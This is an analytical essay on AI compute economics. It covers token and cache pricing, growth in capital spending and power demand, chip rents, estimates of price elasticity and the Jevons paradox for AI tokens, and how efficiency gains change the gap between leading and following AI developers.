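At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, one output token costs as much as 200 tokens read from the cache. Prices are only a rough guide to the work involved, but with a gap this large, a plain count of tokens can be very misleading, for example when a service's customers switch from chatting to running agents.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
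| Tokens read from the cache | 50 trillion | 900 trillion |
| New input tokens | 40 trillion | 80 trillion |
| Output tokens | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Total tokens | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Cost at unchanged prices | $730 million | $1.62 billion |

The number of tokens rises 10-fold but the cost rises only 2.2-fold.

On OpenRouter, agents use about five times as many tokens as people do, and most of what they process is text they have already read (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models. In the sessions they published for testing chips, the cache could supply more than 95% of the input.

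Longer texts have the opposite effect, because the model has to process more earlier text for each new token. Epoch AI calculates that the Blackwell chips can process about 180 billion tokens a second, counting input and output, when requests are the size of the contract, but about 65 billion when requests have 128,000 tokens of input. The average token in the longer requests therefore takes 2.8 times as much of the chips' capacity. Both figures assume that nothing comes from the cache.

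The computing work per token also depends on the size of the model, and Google doesn't publish how its tokens divide between large and small models. Its 6.7-fold growth in tokens could therefore mean anything from a modest rise in computing work to a rise of more than 6.7-fold.

### Capital spending and power

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, almost four times as much as two years earlier, according to Dubach. That brought their total for the first nine months to $560 billion. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion over the year. These five will pass that figure if they spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. Some of the money pays for buildings, power contracts and upkeep.

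The growth in these companies' capital spending is consistent with the growth in chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that their spending is rising about 70% a year, and chip performance per dollar is growing 49% a year. Together, these would multiply the computing power bought by about 2.5 each year (1.70 × 1.49), which matches the yearly growth in the computing power of chips sold. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for nearly 60% of that growth and better chips for the rest.

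Budgets can't keep growing at this rate for long without outside money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Leading developers could still increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, but only until they use most of the supply. After that, sustaining 4-fold growth would require total spending, already approaching $1 trillion, to rise about 2.7-fold a year.

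Electricity is another limit. OpenAI's figures imply about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 at the end of 2025, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, 2.6-fold annual growth in capacity still doubles the power needed each year. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes around two years to build, and in that time the power needed would roughly quadruple. Companies must therefore start building well before demand appears, at the risk of paying for capacity nobody wants. Phillips expects regulatory resistance to new construction, an issue in the November elections, to raise costs further.

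### Rents for old chips

The rent for an H100 chip rose by around 30% in the months after November 2025, because customers who couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones, according to *Silicon ceiling*. An old chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, and the H100's rent would fall by about a third a year if it tracked improvements in new chips' performance per dollar. Amazon had nearly sold out of access to its Trainium2 chips by April, and customers had already reserved much of the capacity of Trainium4, due in 2027. At the end of November, rents were still higher than a year earlier, according to figures from the firms Silicon Data and Ramp that Phillips used.

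The shortage of compute has been expensive for Anthropic, a large buyer. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra. About $5 billion of its compute that quarter came from short-term deals, which it says cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic named these deals as a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has also signed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Earlier in the year, it agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium.

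### Fourteen times as much work

The amount of fixed-capability work that the world's chips could do grows with both capacity and efficiency:

growth in possible work = growth in capacity × growth in efficiency

If computing capacity grows 4.6-fold in a year and better methods cut the compute needed for each task to a third, the chips can do about 14 times as many of the same tasks.

This figure is probably too high because it counts some gains from better chips twice. The 3-fold estimate from Gundlach and colleagues excludes gains from cheaper arithmetic but still includes those from faster memory and better links, which the 4.6 also includes. Using growth in arithmetic capacity instead of the 4.6 gives 2.6 × 3, or about 8-fold. The 3-fold estimate is also uncertain. Its confidence interval on science questions is 1.5 to 6.8, which gives a range of 7-fold to 31-fold even if the 4.6 is exact.

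Suppose the true figure is 14, all the chips were busy at the start of the year, and demand for the old kind of work grew only fivefold. If nothing else needed the chips, nearly two thirds of them would now be idle, and their owners would be cutting rents. Rents rose instead, which suggests that increased use has absorbed the gain.

Memory shortages are the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in rents. Epoch AI found that fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) also treats memory as the main limit on production through 2027. But a shortage alone would raise rents by leaving customers with fewer chips, and they had far more than a year earlier. Since rents and the number of chips both rose, demand at the old rents must have grown faster than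 supply. The shortage helps explain why that demand pushed up rents instead of bringing still more chips onto the market.

Delays in getting chips running could have the same effect. If the wait between sale and operation grew from three months to six, a quarter of the capacity that seemed available at the end of 2025 was not yet running. Long contracts also take chips off the short-term market, so a small rise in demand can cause a large jump in rent for the few that remain. Both would make rents a poor guide to growth in total demand, though neither explains why companies are so keen to reserve chips years ahead.

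Even if demand for chips outgrew supply, people aren't necessarily doing 14 times as much of the old work. The newest models use far more compute per task, and research can use any number of chips without serving customers. Capacity that grew 4.6-fold would be fully used if people ran twice as many tasks and each used 2.3 times as much compute. Chip rents are good evidence that efficiency gains haven't left chips idle, but they don't indicate what the chips are used for.

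Revenue growth shows that customers account for part of the increase. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute over the first nine months was 4.3 times as high. But research still took most of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year. At OpenAI, researchers' own use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI.

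## Whether falling prices raise total spending

When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, but they spend more in total only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. On OpenRouter, spending rose 7.6-fold between January and November 2026 while the average price per token fell 83%. In the last four weeks of that period, use was still growing quickly but spending had stopped rising. Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from such data, partly because they mean different things by "elasticity" and partly because total spending can grow for reasons unrelated to price.

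### Jevons and coal

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, about the probable exhaustion of Britain's coal mines. James Watt's steam engine needed less coal to do the same work, but coal consumption rose because steam power became cheaper and people used far more of it. Jevons rejected the idea that more efficient engines would reduce coal use, writing that "the very contrary is the truth," in a passage quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024).

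Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. Suppose a new engine needs half as much coal per job. If people then run 1.5 times as many jobs as before, coal use still falls by a quarter. If they run three times as many, coal use rises by half. This stronger case is the Jevons paradox. Interest in the paradox revived suddenly in 2025, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025).

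### When a lower price raises spending

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1% fall in price. The simplest demand curve has the same elasticity, e, at every price:

Q = A × p^(−e)

Q is the quantity, p is the price, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of customers and how useful the models are. Multiplying by the price gives total spending:

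spending = p × Q = A × p^(1−e)

A price fall therefore raises spending only if e is greater than 1. If e is exactly 1, use grows just enough to keep spending the same.

Percentages become misleading when changes are large. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, gives the example of a shopper who buys twice as many loaves when the price of bread halves. The bill is unchanged, so the elasticity is 1, even though a 100% rise divided by a 50% fall looks like 2. Logarithms give the right answer:

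e = ln(Q₂/Q₁) ÷ ln(p₁/p₂)

Jevons wrote about how much coal was used, and the equivalent here is total compute rather than total spending. If the price of a token is always proportional to the compute it takes, c, then total compute is proportional to c^(1−e), where e is the price elasticity of demand. Efficiency gains therefore raise total compute use only if e is greater than 1, the same condition as for spending.

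But token prices also fall because chips get cheaper and profit margins shrink. Suppose the price per token falls tenfold while compute per token falls only fourfold. Token use then grows by a factor of 10ᵉ, and total compute by a factor of 10ᵉ ÷ 4.

| Elasticity | Tokens | Compute | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.79 | × 0.32 |
| 0.8 | × 6.3 | × 1.6 | × 0.63 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 2.5 | × 1 |
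| 1.2 | × 15.8 | × 4.0 | × 1.58 |

People who invoke Jevons may mean that cheaper AI raises token use, compute use or spending. In this example, token use rises at any elasticity above zero, compute use rises only above 0.6, and spending rises only above 1. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given science score fell 5.3-fold a year and that the technical gain was 3.2-fold, which puts the threshold for compute at about 0.7. Their mathematics figures put it at about 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.8, cheaper AI would therefore increase demand for chips while reducing total spending on AI.

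### Estimates of how buyers respond

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Their preliminary estimates put the short-run price elasticity of demand just above one, which they say leaves limited scope for Jevons effects. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price fall would raise spending by only 26%. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog post published by whoisnnamdi, uses regressions on OpenRouter data and finds an elasticity of almost exactly one, with price explaining only 18% of the variation in a given model's use.

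Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) give a lower estimate in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They compared versions of models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to May 2026, allowing for differences in capability, speed and other features. A version priced 1% lower had about a 0.7% larger share of tokens.

That estimate may be too low. Sellers change list prices in only 3.5% of the weeks a version is on sale, so the estimate relies mainly on comparisons between cheap and expensive versions. If the expensive ones have advantages that the benchmarks miss, buyers will seem less sensitive to price than they are. Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's very cheap releases of January 2025 as a natural experiment, but posted prices barely moved in response. The same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods, mostly between 0.49 and 0.85. An elasticity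 below one is also hard to reconcile with profit-seeking, since a seller facing it could earn more by raising its price and serving fewer tokens. Some sellers may accept lower profits to win customers, but it would be odd if nearly all did.

The same study finds a much stronger response to capability than to price. Raising a version's capability by one standard deviation across the models on sale multiplies its share by about 15. By these estimates, a seller would have to cut its price about 50-fold to gain as much. When a new model is both better and cheaper, most of its success may therefore have little to do with price.

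These estimates also mostly concern competition between models. A seller that cuts its price alone attracts new use and also takes customers from its rivals. When all sellers cut prices together, they don't gain customers from each other, so total demand should respond less than demand for a single model does.

Growth in the use of a discounted model can greatly overstate how much the discount expanded the market. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that after OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in the summer of 2026, their share of the marketplace's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain in share came from competitors. Some of Terra and Luna's growth was probably new use, because token counts rose at most of the main developers.

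Using earlier OpenRouter data, Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some new models mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took use from existing models.

### OpenRouter's 44-fold year

The figures at the start of this section come from OpenRouter's own analysis, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Paid token use rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. Applying the logarithmic formula to this rise and the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 2.2, twice what Demirer and colleagues found.

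The formula gives the right answer only if A stays constant, and in 2026 it clearly did not. Models improved, more programmers began using agents, and agents worked through longer texts. If A changes, the formula gives:

measured elasticity = e + ln(A₂/A₁) ÷ ln(p₁/p₂)

Token use rose about 44-fold while the average price fell about 5.8-fold. If the true elasticity is 1, the lower price raised token use 5.8-fold and everything else raised it 7.6-fold. If the elasticity is 0.7, the lower price raised use 3.4-fold and everything else 13-fold. If it is 1.2, the lower price raised use 8.2-fold and everything else 5.4-fold. All three combinations produce the same total increase, so the totals alone can't separate the response to price from other growth.

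OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third, and to 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November. Buyers may have become less responsive to lower prices. If OpenRouter calculates its measure from total use and average price, as the formula does, the measure could also fall without any change in how buyers respond.

Suppose the true elasticity is always 0.8 and demand grows 50% a quarter for other reasons. If the price falls 10% in a quarter, token use rises 63% and the measured elasticity is 4.6. If the price falls 60%, token use roughly triples and the measured elasticity is 1.2. The first estimate is much further from 0.8 because the same growth from other causes is divided by a smaller price change.

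Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, interprets OpenRouter's data as showing that token spending is flatlining as elasticity "falls ever closer to zero". Spending is flattening, but the last elasticity reading was 1.2, and spending is flat when elasticity is 1. At an elasticity of zero, spending would fall as fast as the price.

Lower prices still did not raise total spending in the latest four weeks. Compared with the previous four weeks, token use rose 39% and spending growth rounded to zero, so the average price must have fallen about 28%. If token use would have grown by even 10% at unchanged prices, each 1% fall in price raised use by only about 0.7%, which is too little to increase spending. Four weeks is a very short period, though, and buyers may need longer to find uses for cheaper tokens.

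The average price can also fall without a price cut, when buyers move to cheaper models or agents reread more cached text. In the previous section's invented example of a service that switched from chatting to agents, token use rose 10-fold and the bill rose 2.2-fold at unchanged prices. The formula would give an elasticity of 1.5, even though the service was not responding to a price cut.

Adjusting prices for quality also changes the result. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or roughly 35-fold a year. They find that the price of a given quality fell 71% a year, while the average price buyers paid fell only 17% because buyers kept moving to better models. The formula gives an elasticity of 2.9 with the quality-adjusted price and 19 with the average price, but the higher figure is not a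 valid measure of how buyers respond to price.

### What American businesses spent

Ramp's payment records cover American businesses rather than programmers on one marketplace. Ramp (2026) reported in April that businesses' monthly spending on AI had quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026. By September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) had found that the effective price per million tokens had fallen 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents. Businesses would have had to use 69% more tokens to keep their spending constant. Token use was growing, but Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, warned that it might not grow enough to make up for the lower price.

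Much of the growth was in standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. The share of tokens going to the most capable models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, and some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Part of the 41% fall may therefore come from companies choosing cheaper models, not from lower list prices. Prices vary widely between models. According to Ramp, businesses in April paid 7 cents per million tokens for GPT-5-nano, $1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2.31 for the older GPT-4o.

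Monthly spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205, which was the most worrying figure for AI companies. These firms account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to Fortune (2026). But Ramp first put July's figure at about $7,400 and raised it after more transactions arrived. Against that first estimate, the August fall would be about 3%. August's figure could rise in the same way, and many engineers take holidays that month, so the decline is weak evidence of a change in demand.

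Second-hand versions of Ramp's data suggest a much stronger response to price, but their figures are inconsistent. Tunguz reports that token use rose 11.1-fold while the price fell 43% and spending rose 4.7-fold, and calculates an elasticity of 4.3. An 11.1-fold rise in tokens at 57% of the old price would raise spending 6.3-fold, not 4.7-fold. If the token and spending figures are right, the price fell 58% and the elasticity is 2.8. Either elasticity would also include growth in token use that had nothing to do with price.

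### Why Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold

Anthropic's accounts seem to contradict claims of stalling. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's share-offering documents show revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) had reported in August that more than $11.5 billion of that came in the second quarter. First-quarter revenue was therefore at most $4.8 billion, so revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

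Timing explains much of the contrast. OpenRouter's spending also grew rapidly over the full year, and its flat four weeks came in the autumn, after the period these accounts cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he thinks it probably picked up in the fourth.

A company can also grow by taking business from others. If buyers spend $100 million in total and one seller's share rises from 10% to 40%, its revenue quadruples even though total spending hasn't changed. The share of businesses in Ramp's data that paid for Anthropic's products rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in a single month early in 2026, and reached 43.8% by August. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August, so Anthropic can't have grown only by taking business from its main rival.

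The panels also miss many of Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that over 40% of the company's revenue comes from customers who buy its models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud marketplace. Tunguz points out that corporate card records miss these sales and direct deals with large companies. OpenRouter's figures exclude subscriptions, direct purchases from developers and customers who connect their own accounts. OpenRouter users can switch models easily, while a large company that has tested and approved one model for a job may keep paying for it. Spending could therefore flatten on OpenRouter while it keeps rising elsewhere.

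Tunguz sees Anthropic's growth as evidence of an elasticity well above one, because quarterly sales growth jumped from 48% to 132% when Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the cost per task in November 2025. The price cut may have helped, but Opus 4.5 was also a new model, and buyers respond so strongly to capability that the jump could have happened with a much smaller cut, or with none. To measure the effect of price alone, a seller would have to change the price of an existing model for some randomly chosen customers but not others. Sellers could do this easily, but if any have, they haven't published the results.

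### New uses and fixed budgets

People who expect cheaper AI to raise spending in the long run argue that it creates uses nobody would have paid for before. *Photons = Tokens* lists bulk document processing, real-time translation and continuous code generation as examples. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds a feedback loop in which cheaper tokens make new kinds of agents worthwhile, and serving those agents gives providers a reason to find further savings. Short-run estimates would miss most of this, because companies need time to build products and reorganise work around them.

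Even if this is right, spending on tokens won't necessarily keep rising, because most tasks have other costs. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) sets out conditions for a Jevons effect in automated evaluation, the use of AI to judge the quality of work. There must be plenty of evaluation that people want but can't yet afford, and human review and integration must not cost more than running the model.

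These other costs can reverse the effect. Suppose a company runs any task worth more than its total cost, which is the cost of tokens plus $1 for review. Suppose also that halving the total cost always quadruples the number of worthwhile tasks, an elasticity of 2.

| Token cost per task | Total cost per task | Tasks | Spending on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $11 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $1 | $2 | 3,025 | $3,025 |
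| $0.10 | $1.10 | 10,000 | $1,000 |

The first tenfold fall in the token cost triples spending on tokens, and the second brings it back to where it started. Buyers respond to the total cost in the same way throughout, but by the end tokens are only a small part of it. The elasticity with respect to the token price is:

e × token cost ÷ total cost

Elasticity falls from 1.8 to 0.18 over the three rows. At the law firm, a lawyer's check costs $10 and the tokens cost less than a cent, so cheaper tokens would hardly affect the number of summaries. Demand can stay elastic for much longer where a computer can check the work, as it often can in programming. Programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter has classified by use.

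Fixed budgets also limit spending. A department with $1 million a year for AI can buy twice as many tokens when the price halves, but it still spends $1 million, so its elasticity is exactly 1. This could help explain why several short-run estimates are close to 1. Spending could still rise in the long run, because companies can set larger budgets the following year if the extra tokens prove useful.

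Some companies may not have room to increase their spending much. The top 1% of firms in Ramp's data already spend $7,205 per employee each month, or about $86,000 a year, which is more than many salaries. To keep increasing their spending quickly, these firms will need AI to bring in more revenue or replace some of their wage bill. Other firms could instead catch up with them, but that depends more on whether they find valuable work for the models than on token prices falling further.

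The history of other technologies supports either outcome. Tunguz notes that use of artificial light grew about 25,000-fold while spending on it stayed flat as a share of the economy, whereas total spending on copper grew. He thinks the closest parallel to AI so far is computer processors, where ordinary chips became cheaper while each new leading generation enlarged the market in dollars. If AI follows that pattern, spending will grow because buyers want better models, including expensive ones that reason at length, rather than because existing abilities get cheaper. Dubach likewise argues that token use is rising about as fast as prices are falling, so cheaper inference won't increase revenue by itself.

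Compute use could keep growing even if spending stayed flat. With a fixed budget and constant profit margins, buyers would get more compute only as each dollar bought more. At Epoch AI's average rate of chip improvement, the amount they bought would grow 1.49-fold a year, compared with the recent 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of chips sold. Better training methods and smaller models would let buyers do more with that compute but wouldn't change how much they bought.

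## How efficiency gains affect leaders and followers

A developer on a fixed budget can train a better model every year, because methods improve and chips get cheaper. Its richest competitor can do the same. Small developers can therefore build models with abilities that used to be out of their reach, but they don't necessarily get closer to matching the best models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

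Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the result of an efficiency gain into two parts. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys higher performance. They write the relationship as:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

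Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance, and both improve over time. Training a program to recognise 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This fall in cost is an example of the access effect.

Suppose a new capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A large investor reaches that level first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it after further efficiency gains, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the large investor has reached capabilities that the other two can't afford. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will tend to be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and that others will get them later.

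This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true, and Pilz and colleagues later relax each one.

### How long the delay lasts

The delay is easy to calculate if performance depends only on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's effective compute, and its own grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it has gᵗ/k times the leader's present amount. It reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = k, so:

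t = ln k ÷ ln g

| Leader's advantage (k) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |

Older estimates suggest that better training methods multiply a follower's effective computing power by roughly 3 each year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a factor of 6. At the higher rate, a follower that also doubled its computing power every year would reach a factor of 12. At any given rate, each tenfold increase in the leader's advantage adds the same number of years to the follower's delay, so even a very large advantage produces a fairly short delay.

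The leader doesn't stand still in the meantime. If both grow sixfold a year, their effective compute changes as follows, in arbitrary units:

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 600 | 3,600 | 21,600 |
| Follower | 1 | 6 | 36 | 216 |

The follower passes 100 units of effective compute after 2.6 years, when the leader has 10,000. AI is spreading in this example, because a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute gets every new ability within three years of the leader, but it is also concentrated, because the leader always has 100 times as much effective compute. People who argue about whether AI is spreading or concentrating may be describing the same trend.

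### Secret methods

A follower can't grow as fast as the leader if it doesn't know how the leader trains its models. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of the design, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers have not become more open since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their data.

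Private methods that give the leader a fixed efficiency advantage delay a follower less than one might expect. If they make the leader's compute five times as effective, a 100-fold advantage becomes 500-fold, but the delay rises only from 2.6 to 3.5 years for a follower whose effective compute grows sixfold a year. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle if it slows the follower's growth year after year.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how fast a follower could grow with public knowledge alone. Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a follower would take 7.3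 years to close a 100-fold gap, or 4.5 years if its chips also improve at Epoch AI's average rate. The experiment used fairly easy tests and left out reinforcement learning, so a follower today might do better.

Followers also learn when methods leak, when other researchers rediscover them, and when employees change jobs. Distillation gives followers some of the results without the methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If so, a follower's growth rate depends partly on the leader's, and the follower should slow down as it gets close. The formula, which uses one constant rate, would then underestimate the time needed to close the last part of the gap, and it could not be used to predict overtaking.

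### Methods that save more at large scale

The formula also assumes that a new method saves as much for a small developer as for a large one. A 100-fold gap takes 3.7 years to close at the 3.5-fold yearly gain estimated earlier for developers with growing compute, but 7.2 years at the 1.9-fold yearly gain for a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP. Davidson notes that some methods make small models worse.

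Such methods can widen a gap in effective compute when both sides adopt them. If one developer has 100 times another's compute and both switch from LSTMs to transformers, the curves fitted to the two designs imply that an LSTM would need about 600 times as much compute to match the larger developer's transformer as to match the smaller developer's. The larger developer's advantage, measured in the compute an LSTM would need, has therefore grown about sixfold without either developer buying more chips.

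Better data, by contrast, may help small developers most, which would fit Patel and Han's results. A small follower probably gains more from a good public dataset than from the latest model design.

### When budgets grow at different rates

Leaders have increased their spending much faster than most followers could. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, according to Pilz and colleagues. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year and the follower's by g, the delay lengthens each year by:

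ln(G/g) ÷ ln g

Suppose methods improve sixfold a year for both the leader and a follower. The leader's physical compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently has, so its effective compute grows 24-fold. If the follower's budget is fixed, its physical compute grows only 1.49-fold a year, through better chips, and its effective compute grows about 9-fold. With a 100-fold gap at the start, the follower begins 2.1 years behind and is 3.5 years behind after three years. If it also doubles its budget every year, it begins 1.6 years behind and falls only about five weeks further behind each year.

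The leader's spending can't keep growing at that rate forever, for the reasons given in the section on the growth of compute. The largest training runs may already matter less. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any run, a follower that keeps adding chips could eventually train at that scale. It would still have far less compute for the experiments that produce new methods, so its disadvantage would be in g rather than k.

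### Running a model without training it

Most users never train a model. They can rent access to one or download an open-weight one, and someone could also steal a model's parameters. In all these cases the training gap no longer matters, and the delay depends on when the model becomes available and what it costs to run.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect users to catch up faster by running models than by training them. They assume that a user with a fixed budget can run a model 9 times as large each year, based on the slowest price decline in Epoch AI's 2025 study. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model 10 times as large takes 100 times as much compute to train, because the training data grows too. A 100-fold gap in training compute is therefore a 10-fold gap in model size, which closes in about a year. That estimate is optimistic because somebody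 has to build and release the efficient model, and part of the price decline probably came from competition.

Running costs can also keep followers out. At $26.54 per task, running Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort on 100,000 tasks would cost $2.7 million, even for a user who hadn't paid to train it. Two organisations with identical models can also get very different amounts of work from them. If one can run 10 copies and the other 10,000, the first would take 1,000 times as long to search the same code for software flaws. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that, in defence, a leader could keep an advantage by running more copies even after followers' models had become equally good.

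### How much a lead in compute is worth

A constant ratio of compute doesn't imply a constant difference in usefulness. In the training model that Gundlach and colleagues use, a follower spends $1,000 on every training run while the leader starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year for both, and methods 2.8-fold. With C for effective compute, the loss is:

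L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Their assumptions give the following results:

| Year | Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Follower's delay | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70-fold | 3.1 years | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 9.3 years | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110-billion-fold | 18.6 years | 0.01 |

The difference in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because both models are approaching the floor of 1.7. Meanwhile, the follower falls further behind in both compute and time. The last row is impossible in practice, since the leader would have to spend about $110 trillion on one training run, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. But by year 10, when the leader spends a plausible $340 million, the difference in loss is less than half its peak.

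Few people care about loss for its own sake. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the earlier paper, shows that the result depends on the measure. If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% of questions answered correctly, the follower eventually catches up, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. If it has no limit, the gap generally closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Using base-10 logarithms, log log C rises only from 1.4 to 1.7 as compute goes from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰.

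Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, which can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and there is no limit to that. They calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a leader with 100 times the follower's compute makes about half as many errors. If each step of a task is equally likely to go wrong, the two engineers will see quite different gaps:

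| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done correctly, early on | 90% | 95.1% | 5.1 points |
| Steps done correctly, later | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| Longest task completed half the time, early on | 7 steps | 14 steps | 7 steps |
| Longest task completed half the time, later | 69 steps | 141 steps | 72 steps |

The first engineer would soon stop paying for the better model, while the second would have a growing reason to pay for it. At sixfold growth in effective compute, going from the early figures to the later ones would take about eight years. The pattern is more reliable than this timing, because real models have often improved faster on particular tests, partly through reinforcement learning.

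Reinforcement learning is also the main weakness in the argument for convergence. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that models trained by trial and error, or on data generated by other models, can learn skills that human text doesn't contain, and are unsure whether their conclusion applies to such models.

### Meeting a standard and beating a rival

The access effect matters most when a user needs a fixed level of ability. A hospital that needs a model to detect a disease with a given accuracy benefits fully once such a model becomes affordable, and its patients are no worse off if another hospital has a better one. A lot of office work is similar. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore*, reports that spending on Anthropic's flagship model was levelling off in August as customers found cheaper models more than good enough. In some uses, improvements also stop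 helping beyond a certain point. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device with a short list of commands, which would be no more useful if it could recognise rare words.

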